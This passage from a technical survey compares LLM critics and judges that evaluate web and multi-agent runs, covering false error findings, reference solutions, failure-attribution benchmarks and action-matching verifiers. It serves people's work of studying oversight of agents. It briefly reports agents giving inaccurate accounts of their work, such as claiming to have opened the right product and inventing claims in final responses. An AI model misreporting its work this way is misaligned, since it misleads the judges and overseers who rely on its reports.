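With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B flagged nearly as many steps, but far fewer of its findings were false. It saw the same evidence both times, so the extra reasoning accounts for the difference. Qwen3-235B had the lowest rate of false findings, partly because it flagged steps less readily. The annotators fully endorsed 148 of its findings, compared with 250 for GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort.

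Some of the false findings may still come from missing context, because the critics, unlike the annotators, could not see later steps. In one published example, the critic objected too early to a reasonable intermediate step. The prompt also told critics to report any error, including inefficient or unnecessary actions, which probably encouraged weak objections. The annotators reviewed only flagged steps, so the number of errors the critics missed and the share of correct steps they flagged are unknown.

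### Judges of web agents

Most human-labelled evidence on web agents concerns verdicts on whole runs. The nearest equivalent of a false error finding is a judge rejecting a successful run. Papers in this area usually count success as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a failed run that the judge accepted, which this report calls a missed error.

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs of web agents and had six experts label them. They then tested a judge built on GPT-4o mini with the last web page of each run shown as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's structure), as both, or not at all.

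| Last page shown as | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Text outline | 14% | 39% |
| Text outline and screenshot | 18% | 38% |
| Screenshot | 22% | 36% |
| Not shown | 26% | 39% |

Hiding the page nearly doubled the share of successful runs that the judge rejected, compared with showing the text outline. This fits *ExComm*'s warning, and here the hidden material is something the agent actually saw on the web. But adding a screenshot to the text outline also led the judge to reject successful runs more often. Lù and colleagues suspect that the extra material distracted it.

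A judge can also be too lenient when the page is hidden from it. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one. A judge without the screenshot accepted the agent's description.

Dozens of screenshots from a long run can be too much for a judge, but a judge that sees only the last one misses the intermediate steps. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a compromise called WebJudge. A model first lists the task's requirements and rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5. The judge then sees only the highly rated screenshots, along with the list of the agent's actions. Its verdicts agreed with human labels about 85% of the time.

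WebJudge also leaves out the agent's final response, this time deliberately, because Xue and colleagues found that these responses often contained invented claims that misled the judge. So the kind of material a judge sees matters as well as the amount. The agent's account of its work can mislead the judge, while the pages the agent visited let the judge check that account.

Selecting screenshots by their overall relevance could still drop the only evidence for a minor requirement. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore select the most relevant screenshots separately for each requirement. They report that their judge accepts 1–8% of failed runs, while WebJudge accepts at least 22%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of screenshot selection, because their judge also uses a newer model and includes several other changes.

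Rosset and colleagues also describe false findings that no amount of evidence would prevent. When a language model writes the list of requirements, it often adds some that are not in the task, and the judge then penalises the agent for not meeting them.

Judges still reject many successful runs. *VeriCUA* (October 2026) reported that a judge that reads both images and text rejected 30% of successful runs on AndroidWorld (phone apps), 25% on OSWorld (desktop software) and 40% on ScienceBoard (scientific software). The judge also accepted between 15% and 28% of failed runs, so it was not simply too strict. These rates cover all the judge's mistakes, including any it made with the relevant screen in view.

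## How a critic uses a reference solution, step by step

The critic in *ExComm* gets the correct intermediate results but no extra tool outputs, so it can check a date in an agent's notes without seeing the web page the date came from. The full prompt is in the paper's appendix.

### What the critic receives

The prompt contains the problem, a reference solution, a reference answer and the log of one agent's run. The reference answer is listed separately, presumably because the critic must later judge whether the agent's final answer was right, and a worked solution may not state the answer in the form the benchmark requires.

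At each step, the log records the result of the agent's action separately from the changes to its notes. This helps because an agent can find the right value but write down the wrong one. If the log includes the text of the search result, the critic can catch this mistake without a reference solution.

Four agents usually work on the same question, but the critic reads one agent's log at a time. The prompt instructs the critic to ignore minor tool errors and the other agents' errors.

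### What the critic has to report

The prompt defines a "factual error" as an intermediate result that the agent derives incorrectly, or keeps although it is wrong, and that affects the agent's decisions. A correct date with no visible source is therefore not a factual error. This definition suits incomplete traces better than one that counts every ungrounded statement as a hallucination. But a critic can apply it only if it can check the date against the reference, tool outputs in the trace or its own memory.

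For each error, *ExComm*'s critic gives a description, the step where the agent introduced the error, and the step where the agent corrected it, or "N/A" if it never did. The critic therefore has to follow each error to the end of the run. Under the original ProcessBench prompt, which *Step-KTO* (2025) reprints, a critic reports only the earliest error and has no reason to read past it.

*InT* (2026) has a prompt for critiquing written reasoning that also instructs the model to check whether later steps correct an error. The model discards corrected errors and keeps the first uncorrected one. *ExComm* uses both corrected and uncorrected errors to measure how often agents correct themselves.

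The prompt ends with a "final check": if the final answer is wrong, there must be at least one uncorrected error. The critic also must not mark an error as recovered if a related misconception still led the agent to a wrong conclusion. This includes cases where the agent writes down a correction and then carries on as before.

### The bridge question under three conditions

In the invented bridge example, the agent correctly found that the bridge opened in 1931 and that the town passed 50,000 inhabitants in 1964, and it answered 33. In a second, failed run, the agent opened the same census table, misread 1964 as 1946 and answered 1946 − 1931 = 15. In both runs, the critic sees what the agent wrote but not what the searches returned.

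| The critic also has | Correct run (1931, 1964, answer 33) | Failed run (1931, 1946, answer 15) |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | It may object to 1931 | It sees no sign of failure and may object to 1931 |
| The answer, 33 | The answer matches | Something is wrong, in step 1 or step 2 |
| The full solution | Both dates match | 1946 should be 1964, so step 2 is wrong |

Without a reference, the failed run looks as good as the correct one, because the subtraction is right in both and neither date is implausible. A critic that has memorized 1929 as the opening date might wrongly flag step 1 in both runs and miss the actual error in the failed one.

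The reference answer, 33, helps the critic a lot with the correct run. It shows that the agent succeeded and that the critic's own date doesn't fit, because 1964 − 1929 is 35. Two wrong dates 33 years apart would also give 33, but that is unlikely to happen by chance.

For the failed run, the answer shows only that something is wrong. Let b be the year the bridge opened and p the year the town passed 50,000. The critic knows that

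p − b = 33

but the agent has p = 1946 and b = 1931. One equation doesn't settle two unknowns. If the bridge date is right, p must be 1964. If the town date is right, b must be 1913. Both repairs happen to swap the last two digits of a year, so neither is the more natural misreading. The critic can at least drop its own 1929, which would make the answer 17.

The full solution lists 1931 and 1964, so the critic can see that step 1 matches it and step 2 does not. The subtraction in step 3 is correct, so the critic can attribute the 15 to the wrong date. The critic still can't tell whether the agent misread the table or the table listed 1946, but it can identify step 2 as the error either way.

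This works because the solution contains the two values the agent needed. In mathematics, the match can be poorer. In one example from *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025), the student takes six steps and the reference solution three, and no intermediate values match until the fourth step. The researchers had a model rewrite each reference solution to follow the student's method, then gave the rewritten version to the model looking for the first error. On grade-school problems, Llama3-70B identified the exact step 43% of the time with no solution, 50% with the original solution and 61% with the rewritten one. For GPT-4o, rewriting made almost no difference (64% and 65%).

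Agents on the open web can probably choose from more routes than students can, so when an agent takes a valid route that differs from the reference solution, the critic may have few values to compare.

### Seeing whether the agent recovered

Suppose the agent misreads the table, then opens it again and changes its notes. If it now writes 1964, which matches the solution, the critic can record that the agent made the error in step 2 and corrected it on the second visit. But the agent might read the wrong row and write 1956, which leads to an answer of 25.

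The notes change in both cases, so a change alone does not show that the agent corrected its error. With only the reference answer, the critic can determine that 25 is wrong, but not whether the new date, 1956, is also wrong. If 1956 were right, the error would be in the bridge's date, which would have to be 1923. The full solution shows that the agent replaced one wrong year with another and did not correct the error.

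*ExComm* calls the reference solution a "roadmap" that lets the critic check whether the run gets back on course. The paper says this makes recovery much easier to detect but does not test the claim.

Comparing values also helps because agents sometimes correct an error without saying so. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, labelled 1,403 errors made by agents that operate browsers and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them, and in 172 of those cases no step clearly showed the agent noticing its mistake. In one example from the paper, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already has the information it needs, then picks the right product. A critic that looked for an admission of error would miss that recovery.

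An agent can also notice a mistake several steps before fixing it. In a flight search, an agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, noticed at step 5 and returned to the airline's site at step 8. Duan and colleagues record the two moments separately, along with the observable state that counts as recovery from each error. With the prompt in *ExComm*, a critic reports only the step where the agent corrected the error, so one critic might report step 5 and another step 8. The recovery rate would be the same either way, because it depends only on whether a correction happened.

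### When the critic has to find something

The final check can force a false finding when the critic can't see why the run failed. In the failed bridge run, a critic with only the answer has two equally suspect steps and no way to say that it can't choose. More generally, if k steps look equally likely and one of them is the cause, a critic that must name one makes a false error finding with probability

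1 − 1/k

which is one half for the bridge and 80% for five suspect steps.

A reference solution solves this only if it includes the correct version of the value the agent got wrong. One that just lists steps, such as "find the opening date, open the census table, subtract", gives the critic little more than the answer does. The sample walkthrough in the GAIA paper mostly lists steps this way.

Some failed runs contain no factual error. An agent could find every fact but be marked wrong for giving the answer in the wrong form, or it could run out of time before answering. The reference answer could be out of date. The cause could also be something the critic must ignore under the prompt, such as a tool error. In each case, the prompt still includes the statement that there "MUST be at least one Factual Error".

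*ExComm* does not report how often its critics invented an error to satisfy the rule. The closest evidence comes from Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), who put similar pressure on models checking physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They took 50 solutions they had labelled error-free and told seven models that a different, wrong answer was known to be correct. This raised the share of solutions the models flagged by 58 percentage points, compared with giving them the true answer. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases (83%), the model placed the supposed error in a reasoning step rather than the conclusion.

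Those models were allowed to report no error, but believing the answer was wrong still led them to find fault with correct steps. Requiring a critic to list at least one error would probably make this worse, as would giving it a trace that lacks the evidence for a step.

The instructions in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) would be even riskier for agents. A model must find the mistake in its own failed solution and name exactly one step, stopping at the first it can't justify from the problem statement and earlier verified steps. This is reasonable for a self-contained problem, but in an agent trace without search results, the first such step is often the first web lookup. In the bridge example, the model would name step 1, which is correct.

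### The recovery rates

*ExComm* uses its critic mainly to measure how often agents correct their own errors. If the critic finds R corrected errors and U uncorrected ones, the recovery rate is

R / (R + U)

Three models served as the critic (Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite), and the paper reports their average. The runs come from GAIA and from two years of AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. The table compares four agents working independently with four that use *ExComm*'s communication method.

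| Agents | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA Level 1 | GAIA Level 2 | GAIA Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, independent | 32.6% | 20.5% | 16.6% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, communicating | 50.6% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 30.7% | 25.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, independent | 67.1% | 59.6% | 43.3% | 38.5% | 30.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, communicating | 70.7% | 76.3% | 61.7% | 53.7% | 46.5% | 61.8% |

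The averages include AIME, where agents have a code interpreter but no web search. On GAIA alone, the average rises from 13.1% to 33.0% for the Gemini agents and from 37.5% to 54.0% for the Qwen agents. For Qwen, independent agents that periodically reviewed their own work are a stronger baseline, averaging 57.7% over all five sets, about four points below the communicating agents.

The agents' average accuracy also improved, from 39.8% to 46.2% for Gemini and from 56.7% to 62.3% for Qwen. The agents never saw the reference solutions, so the solutions did not cause this improvement. After each step, one component compares the agents' notes, uses tools to settle contradictions and sends the result to the agents involved. Another redirects agents whose plans have become too similar.

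False findings could distort the recovery rates in either direction if the critic reports them in addition to the real errors. Suppose the agents make 20 real errors and correct 8, a rate of 40%. Ten additional false findings would lower the rate to 27% if the critic marked them all as uncorrected, and raise it to 60% if it marked them all as corrected. A critic might mark them as corrected in successful runs, where it doubts a correct step and then sees the agent reach the right answer. If a forced finding blames the wrong step but replaces a real uncorrected error, the count of uncorrected errors is still correct.

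The final check also ties the recovery rate to accuracy. If a share w of runs ends in a wrong answer and the critic lists m errors per run on average, then a critic that obeys the rule can report a recovery rate of at most

1 − w/m

With 1.5 errors per run, the ceiling is 40% if 90% of runs fail and 47% if 80% fail. So agents that answer more questions correctly can get a higher recovery rate partly because the rule applies to fewer of their runs. The paper does not report m, so the size of this effect is unknown.

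It probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers added their components one at a time for Gemini agents on AIME 2024. Comparing notes and passing on corrections as suggestions raised majority-vote accuracy from 65.3% to 71.4%, but recovery only from 32.6% to 33.6%. Adding the component that redirects similar plans then raised recovery to 50.6% and accuracy by only about one point.

This is odd because the component designed to correct errors hardly changed how many errors the agents corrected. The redirected agents may have worked out the same values again by a better route, or the critics may have mistaken a change of plan for a correction. Human labels on a sample of these runs would help decide between these explanations.

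### What the paper leaves untested

*ExComm* does not compare any of its critics' findings with human labels. It relies on an earlier result that language models agree well with experts on ProcessBench, but that result concerns mathematics, other models and a simpler task. Averaging three critics can cancel out their individual quirks, but not a mistake that all three make because the same page is missing. The paper also doesn't report separate figures for each critic, so it is unclear how far they agree.

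Other studies also rely on a language model to count recoveries. *ReflectPO* (2026) uses a GPT-5.6 model to list an agent's erroneous steps and identify which ones the agent later fixed, and reports a step recovery rate of 18.74% for agents built on Qwen3-8B. Duan and colleagues were more careful, having two models label the errors independently and three researchers check every label. When the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trace. Their overall recovery rate of 52% covers different tasks and agents from those in *ExComm*, so it can't confirm or refute that paper's figures.

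A small sample can be enough for a useful check. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models on mathematics, compared three judges with human labels on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. When given a correct reference solution, none of the judges rejected a correct solution, and the first mistake they chose was on average 1.2 to 3.8 sentences away from the one people chose. A similar sample of GAIA runs would show how often *ExComm*'s critic objects to correct steps.

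The source of the GAIA reference solutions also matters, but the paper doesn't state it. They may be the GAIA annotators' walkthroughs or expanded versions of them. A successful agent's run can also serve as a reference. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), a judge that labels errors and recoveries receives the highest-scoring run on the same task. Such a run is likely to contain tool outputs and intermediate values, but it may also contain mistakes.

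In a separate analysis of independent Gemini agents, *ExComm* checks whether each error the critic found conflicts with what the other agents believed at that point. It reports that 67.0% of the errors on GAIA do. The model that sorts the errors can also label one "not an error", but the paper excludes those cases without reporting how many there were. That number would be directly relevant to how often the critic reports false errors.

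That number would be only a rough estimate of the critic's false findings, because the sorting prompt contains no reference solution. For example, if the critic wrongly objected to 1931 and another agent had wrongly written 1929, the sorting model could count the objection as a genuine error that conflicts with another agent's belief. The figure of 67.0% may therefore include some false findings.

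Most importantly, the paper does not report running the critic without the reference solution. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest comparison. It tested three methods of failure attribution on three sets of agent traces, using three models, with and without what it calls the ground-truth solution. Step-level accuracy rose with the solution in 13 of the 27 comparisons, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 4. It is unclear whether this "solution" contains the intermediate results or only the final answer. All the traces came from failed runs, so the test did not measure false findings on successful ones.

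## Does knowing the correct final answer help a critic find the failing step?

Bi and colleagues' mixed result is not unusual. When other researchers gave critics of failed runs the correct final answer, step-level accuracy rose in some comparisons and fell in others. Most of these researchers used Who&When, the benchmark whose logs leave out the inputs the agents worked from.

### The Who&When benchmark

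*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed failure attribution as a task for language models and introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure it. The benchmark has 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. Captain-Agent produced 126 of the runs, none longer than 10 steps, and Magentic-One produced the other 58, some as long as 130 steps. Both systems are also in TraceElephant.

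The critic has to name the "decisive error". Let τ be the failed run, and let τ′ be the run that would have followed if one agent had acted correctly at step t, with later steps adjusted to match. With Z = 1 for a failure and Z = 0 for a success, the mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

A mistake that didn't affect the outcome doesn't meet this condition, and if several mistakes do, the earliest one counts. In the failed bridge run, correcting 1946 to 1964 in step 2 changes the answer from 15 to 33, so step 2 is decisive.

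Three annotators applied this definition by working through the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. When an agent had searched the web, they visited the sites themselves to see whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it, so they had evidence that the critics lacked. They were still unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

### GPT-4o with and without the answer

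Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of showing a log to GPT-4o. In the first, it read the whole log at once and named a step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped as soon as it judged a step to be mistaken. In the third, it did a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error until one step was left. The table gives step-level accuracy.

| How GPT-4o read the log | Captain-Agent, no answer | Captain-Agent, with answer | Magentic-One, no answer | Magentic-One, with answer |
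|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 13.53% | 12.50% | 3.51% | 5.26% |
| Step by step | 15.31% | 25.51% | 8.77% | 7.02% |
| Binary search | 16.59% | 23.98% | 6.90% | 6.90% |

The largest gain, from 15.31% to 25.51%, amounts to about 13 more logs.

Knowing the correct final answer improved accuracy at naming the right agent in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 15.5 points. Accuracy at finding the failing step rose in three comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one, although Zhang and colleagues write that the answer improved accuracy in every case.

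Both falls are tiny. One log in 126 equals 0.8 points, so the fall from 13.53% to 12.50% is about one log. The fall from 8.77% to 7.02% is also one log, from five correct to four. (These percentages match shares of 57 logs rather than 58, so one log seems to be missing.) The all-at-once gain on Magentic-One is also one log. Only the two large gains on the Captain-Agent logs, of about 13 and 9 logs, clearly need an explanation.

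Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing the correct answer lets the critic notice when an agent has taken the whole run in the wrong direction. This could matter most to a critic reading one step at a time, because it can't see where the run ends up.

### Later models on the same logs

Several groups have since repeated the comparison with other models. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose models and its own 8-billion-parameter model, trained for failure attribution. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the small model Qwen3.5-9B. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) used four models, including Claude Opus 5.

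The table shows step-level accuracy on the Captain-Agent logs when the critic read the whole log at once. It is sorted by accuracy without the answer. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of these logs, and a content filter blocked one log for Opus 5.

| Critic | No answer | With answer | Change in logs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.56% | 3.97% | −2 | *AgenTracer* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.73% | 2.38% | −8 | *AgenTracer* |
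| Qwen3-32B | 8.73% | 9.52% | +1 | *AgenTracer* |
| GPT-4o | 13.53% | 12.50% | −1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.46% | 21.16% | +2 (of 63) | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.90% | 29.52% | +10 | *AgenTracer* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.86% | 29.52% | +5 | *AgenTracer* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.52% | 31.32% | +2 | *AgenTracer* |
| Qwen3-Coder | 32.54% | 34.13% | +2 | *AgenTracer* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.83% | 40.65% | +2 | *AgenTracer* |
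| Claude Opus 5 | 46.40% | 44.00% | −3 | Bakish and colleagues |

Comparisons across a row are more reliable than comparisons down a column, because each group used its own set-up. For Claude Sonnet 4 without the answer, *AgenTracer* reports 38.83%, while Bakish and colleagues report 20.63% for the same model reading the same raw logs in one go. That gap is larger than any change in this table from giving the model the answer.

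The answer helped less on the much longer Magentic-One logs. Of the nine models in *AgenTracer*, including the trained one, seven improved on the Captain-Agent logs and two got worse. On the Magentic-One logs, two improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found a similar contrast across nine attribution methods. Seven improved and two got worse on the shorter logs, while three improved, three got worse and three stayed the same on the longer ones. Even when the answer shows that something went wrong, a critic still has dozens of steps to choose from in a long run. There are also so few Magentic-One logs that a gain or loss is hard to distinguish from chance.

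*AgenTracer* concludes that the correct answer "may sometimes mislead the attribution process". Its two examples concern naming the right agent, not the right step. When the critic was given the answer, Qwen3-Coder's agent-level accuracy on the Magentic-One logs fell from 60.35% to 51.72%, a difference of five logs, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 50.79% to 46.03% on a separate set of mathematical runs. Step-level accuracy also fell in both cases. The paper describes its observation as consistent with the Who&When results, although Zhang and colleagues had written that the answer always helped.

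The results for Opus 5 support giving the critic the correct answer the least. Bakish and colleagues tested the model with four methods. Two of these, CHIEF and their own Adaptive Influence Graphs, turn the log into a graph before identifying the failing step.

| Method with Claude Opus 5 | Captain-Agent, no answer | Captain-Agent, with answer | Magentic-One, no answer | Magentic-One, with answer |
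|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 46.40% | 44.00% | 22.41% | 18.97% |
| Step by step | 42.40% | 40.80% | 25.86% | 22.40% |
| CHIEF | 45.24% | 44.44% | 18.97% | 27.59% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | 55.20% | 52.00% | 29.31% | 27.59% |

Accuracy fell in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, CHIEF got five more of the Magentic-One logs right. When Bakish and colleagues ran their own method with three other models, accuracy fell in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. They conclude that knowing the answer doesn't consistently help. They attribute the drops with their own method, none larger than four runs, to sampling noise.

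### A more consistent gain on TraceElephant

Bakish and colleagues also write that accuracy falls similarly wherever researchers report results both with and without the answer, but they overlook TraceElephant, the benchmark with fuller traces. Chen and colleagues tested five methods there on three agent systems, using GPT-4o, and both agent-level and step-level accuracy rose with the answer in all 15 combinations. Step-level accuracy for the critic that opens steps as needed rose from 26.1% to 30.3%, a gain of about nine of the 220 runs.

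For SWE-Agent, where test results replaced the correct answer, step-level accuracy rose from 27.3% to 29.6%, a gain of only one run out of 44.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a critic that can rerun the agents can partly make up for not having the answer, but the results support this only weakly. Without the answer, the critic that reran the system lost 5.7 points of step-level accuracy, the most of the five methods. As a share of its accuracy, it lost less than three of the other methods but more than the critic that opened steps without rerunning anything.

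GPT-4o's all-at-once accuracy rose by 5.4 points on TraceElephant when it was given the correct answer, but fell by one point on the Captain-Agent logs in Who&When. TraceElephant's fuller traces may explain the difference, because a critic that sees each agent's inputs has more to check against the answer. But the two benchmarks also differ in their runs and in how their annotators chose the decisive step. A better test would hide the agents' inputs both from critics that have the answer and from critics that don't, but Chen and colleagues hid them only from critics that had it.

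### What these comparisons leave out

All the runs in both benchmarks had failed, and the critic's task was to find the step responsible. It therefore had little to learn from the answer about whether the agent had succeeded, which was the most useful thing the answer could show in the bridge example. Without successful runs, the comparisons can't measure how often critics find fault with correct work, or whether knowing the answer would make them do so less often. They may understate the answer's value to a critic that first has to decide whether anything went wrong.

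The comparisons don't test intermediate results either. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues simply put the correct answer after the question. Chen and colleagues used the official answers for the web tasks. *AgenTracer* is less clear, because a table caption says the critics had access to the "ground truth trajectory" while the text refers only to the ground truth. But Zhang and colleagues don't list worked solutions among the contents of Who&When, so critics on that benchmark probably had only the final answer.

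Even when a critic knows the final answer, several steps can remain equally suspect. In the failed bridge run, for example, only the full solution showed which date was wrong. The small and inconsistent effects of giving critics the final answer are therefore poor evidence about the effect of the reference solution in *ExComm*.

### Why the answer sometimes seems to hurt

Many of the reversals could be chance. Suppose the answer made Opus 5 lose four logs and gain none. If the answer really made no difference, four changes would still all go the same way with probability

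2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%

Statistical significance at the usual 5% threshold requires at least six changes in one direction with none in the other. Changes in the opposite direction weaken the evidence. Neither of GPT-4o's falls can meet this standard, nor can any of the falls with Adaptive Influence Graphs.

GPT-4o got 13 more logs right when it was given the correct final answer, and this gain was probably not chance. It got only about 19 logs right without the answer, and the gain would not be statistically significant only if seeing the answer had made it get more than about 12 of those 19 wrong.

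Nearly all of the scores with Opus 5 fell when it was given the correct answer, and that pattern is harder to dismiss than any single drop. But the four methods used the same logs and labels, so a few logs on which the answer happens to confuse the model could lower several scores at once.

Another possibility is that the strongest models don't need the answer because they can already work out what went wrong. This would fit the step-by-step results on the Captain-Agent logs, where GPT-4o gained ten points with the answer and Opus 5 lost 1.6. In the table of all-at-once results, the two smallest models in *AgenTracer* got worse, most mid-range models improved, and Opus 5 got slightly worse. Perhaps the weakest models can't make use of the answer.

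The model can't be the whole explanation, though. Giving CHIEF the reference answer raised its accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 45.60% to 52.00% on the Captain-Agent logs, according to figures that Bakish and colleagues take from the CHIEF paper. With the same model and logs, the answer lowered the accuracy of Adaptive Influence Graphs from 53.17% to 50.00%. Having each critic answer the question itself first could test the explanation. If it is right, the reference answer should help mainly on the questions the critic got wrong.

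Knowing the correct answer may also fail to help because critics tend to blame a visible symptom. In an example from *AgenTracer*, agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in the first quarter of 2024. One agent retrieved a file with the wrong date in step 2, a code error followed in step 6, and the agents eventually wrongly answered "North". Qwen3-8B blamed the code error. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested that there was a deeper cause but did not find it, and the trained model correctly chose step 2. The name of the correct region would have confirmed that "North" was wrong without pointing to the file.

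Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use the term "downstream contamination" for the general problem that, after an early mistake, later steps work from bad information and can look worse than the mistake itself. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents' attempts to recover in the following steps also went wrong.

This explains why an answer might add little, but it explains a fall in accuracy less convincingly. For accuracy to fall, the answer would have to draw critics further towards the end of the run, where the mismatch appears. The harm should then be clear on the Captain-Agent logs, where the decisive error comes on average at the fourth of about nine steps, but the answer helped most models on those logs.

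Disputed labels could hide some of the benefit. Suppose a share d of the labels has nothing to do with the real cause of the failure. The answer can't systematically improve a critic's score on those logs, so a true gain of g would appear as roughly

(1 − d) × g

Chen and colleagues considered 21% of Who&When failures too ambiguous to attribute. If the labels for those failures were effectively random, a true gain of 10 points would appear as about 8, so random labels can shrink a gain but not reverse it.

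A reversal would require the critic's choices to differ systematically from the labels on which step to blame. For example, a critic with the answer might find the step where a wrong fact first appeared, while the label is a later agent that should have caught it. The critic would then be marked wrong even though it used the answer well.

Such disagreements can have large effects. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied failed runs of customer-service agents on the benchmark τ-bench. Many of those agents had given up, and under the labelling convention, the point where an agent gave up counted as the decisive step. Explaining this convention to a judge built on Mistral-Small-24B raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. These gains were far larger than those from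 providing the correct answer in any step-level comparison on Who&When or TraceElephant.

### Scoring well without reading the log

The position of the labelled step can also make a critic look more skilful than it is. Naagarajan and Streif scored rules that choose a step by its position alone. Always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time on the Captain-Agent logs in Who&When, and always naming the last step is right 12.1% of the time on the Magentic-One logs.

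GPT-4o's best original score on the Magentic-One logs, 8.77%, is below that. Its best score on the Captain-Agent logs is about 9.5 points above the first-step rule, but the uncertainty interval runs from −1 to +19 points, so the lead may be due to chance. The trained model in *AgenTracer* clearly beats the rule on the Captain-Agent logs, with the answer (42.9%) and without it (37.3%).

The problem is much worse on τ-bench. Always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs, mainly because the labels often mark where the agent gave up. Replaying a larger set of 596 failed runs confirmed a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them. For failures with a confirmed step, rules that pick a step by its position did little better than random guessing. These rules also gain little on the mathematical solutions in ProcessBench.

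Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting a critic's lead over the best positional rule:

L = accuracy of the critic − accuracy of the best positional rule

This correction puts GPT-4o's largest gain in context. Without the answer, reading step by step, it scored slightly below the first-step rule, and with the answer it scored well above it. But the correction cannot change the size of the gain, because the same rule applies in both conditions and cancels out:

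L(with) − L(without) = accuracy(with) − accuracy(without)

The answer could still improve a critic's score by changing where in the run the critic tends to pick steps. For instance, if the answer made GPT-4o more likely to pick the opening steps, its accuracy on the Captain-Agent logs could rise even if it understood the runs no better. Comparing the positions of the steps it picked with and without the answer would help show whether this happened.

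Researchers making future comparisons also need to check what information the critic receives. Naagarajan and Streif found that the released Who&When code always supplies the correct answer, so anyone who runs it unchanged is testing critics that have the answer. When they ran it with Qwen2.5-7B, giving the model each full log at once, it identified the right step in 15.1% of the Captain-Agent logs, slightly less often than a rule that always picks the first step.

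## What a full reference adds, for agent runs and for single answers

Giving critics the final answer helped little when they had already been told that a run had failed. A reference that also covers the steps before the answer should help more, but few researchers have tested this on agents. In the closest studies, researchers match an agent's actions to a correct sequence, score runs against a worked solution, or explain failures using a full record of a simulated world. The evidence on judges of single answers is better, because researchers have run the same judges with and without a reference.

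### Matching an agent's actions to a correct sequence

Gaia2 is a successor to GAIA that runs on a simulated smartphone instead of the open web. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta Superintelligence Labs, introduced it along with the software that runs the simulation. The agent has 101 tools in apps such as email, calendar and messaging. In one example, a user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother and forward it to the user's father as soon as it arrives.

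The software divides tools into those that only read, such as email search, and those that write, such as sending an email. For each task, human annotators recorded the smallest set of writing actions that solves it, and which of those actions depend on which. The ARE Verifier compares a run with this set, whose members the paper calls oracle actions:

1. It counts how often the agent used each writing tool. If the counts differ from those in the reference, the run fails.
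2. It sorts the oracle actions so that each one comes after the actions it depends on.
3. For each oracle action, it looks for an agent action with the same tool and equivalent arguments. Identifiers, such as which email the agent replied to, must match exactly. For free text, an LLM sees the task and both versions and decides whether they are equivalent.
4. It checks that the agent had already carried out the actions on which this one depends. If the task sets a delay, such as ordering a cab after three minutes without a reply, the timing must fall within a tolerance window.
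5. The run passes if every oracle action has a match.

If actions A and B both depend only on C, the agent can do them in either order after C. It can also read any amount, because many searches can lead to the same correct action.

The verifier therefore can't report any error in a lookup, real or invented. For the bridge question, the only writing action would be a message to the user containing the number 33, so the verifier would check only the final answer. An intermediate result enters the reference only if the agent has to write it somewhere, as with the password.

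The verifier is also stricter than a critic that tracks recovery. If an agent adds a calendar event in the wrong place, deletes it and adds it again correctly, the critic in *ExComm* could record a corrected error, but the verifier would fail the run because the number of writing actions would no longer match the reference's. The verifier also rejects an agent that sends the right message through the Messages app when the reference uses the Chats app. To limit such false rejections, the annotators wrote tasks that only one set of writing actions can solve, which is rarely guaranteed for questions about the open web.

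### Using the same criteria in a single prompt

The Meta researchers tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. They compared it with a prompted LLM that judged each run on its own. Both used Llama 3.3 70B. In the table, precision is the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the method accepted.

| Method | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
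|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted LLM | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

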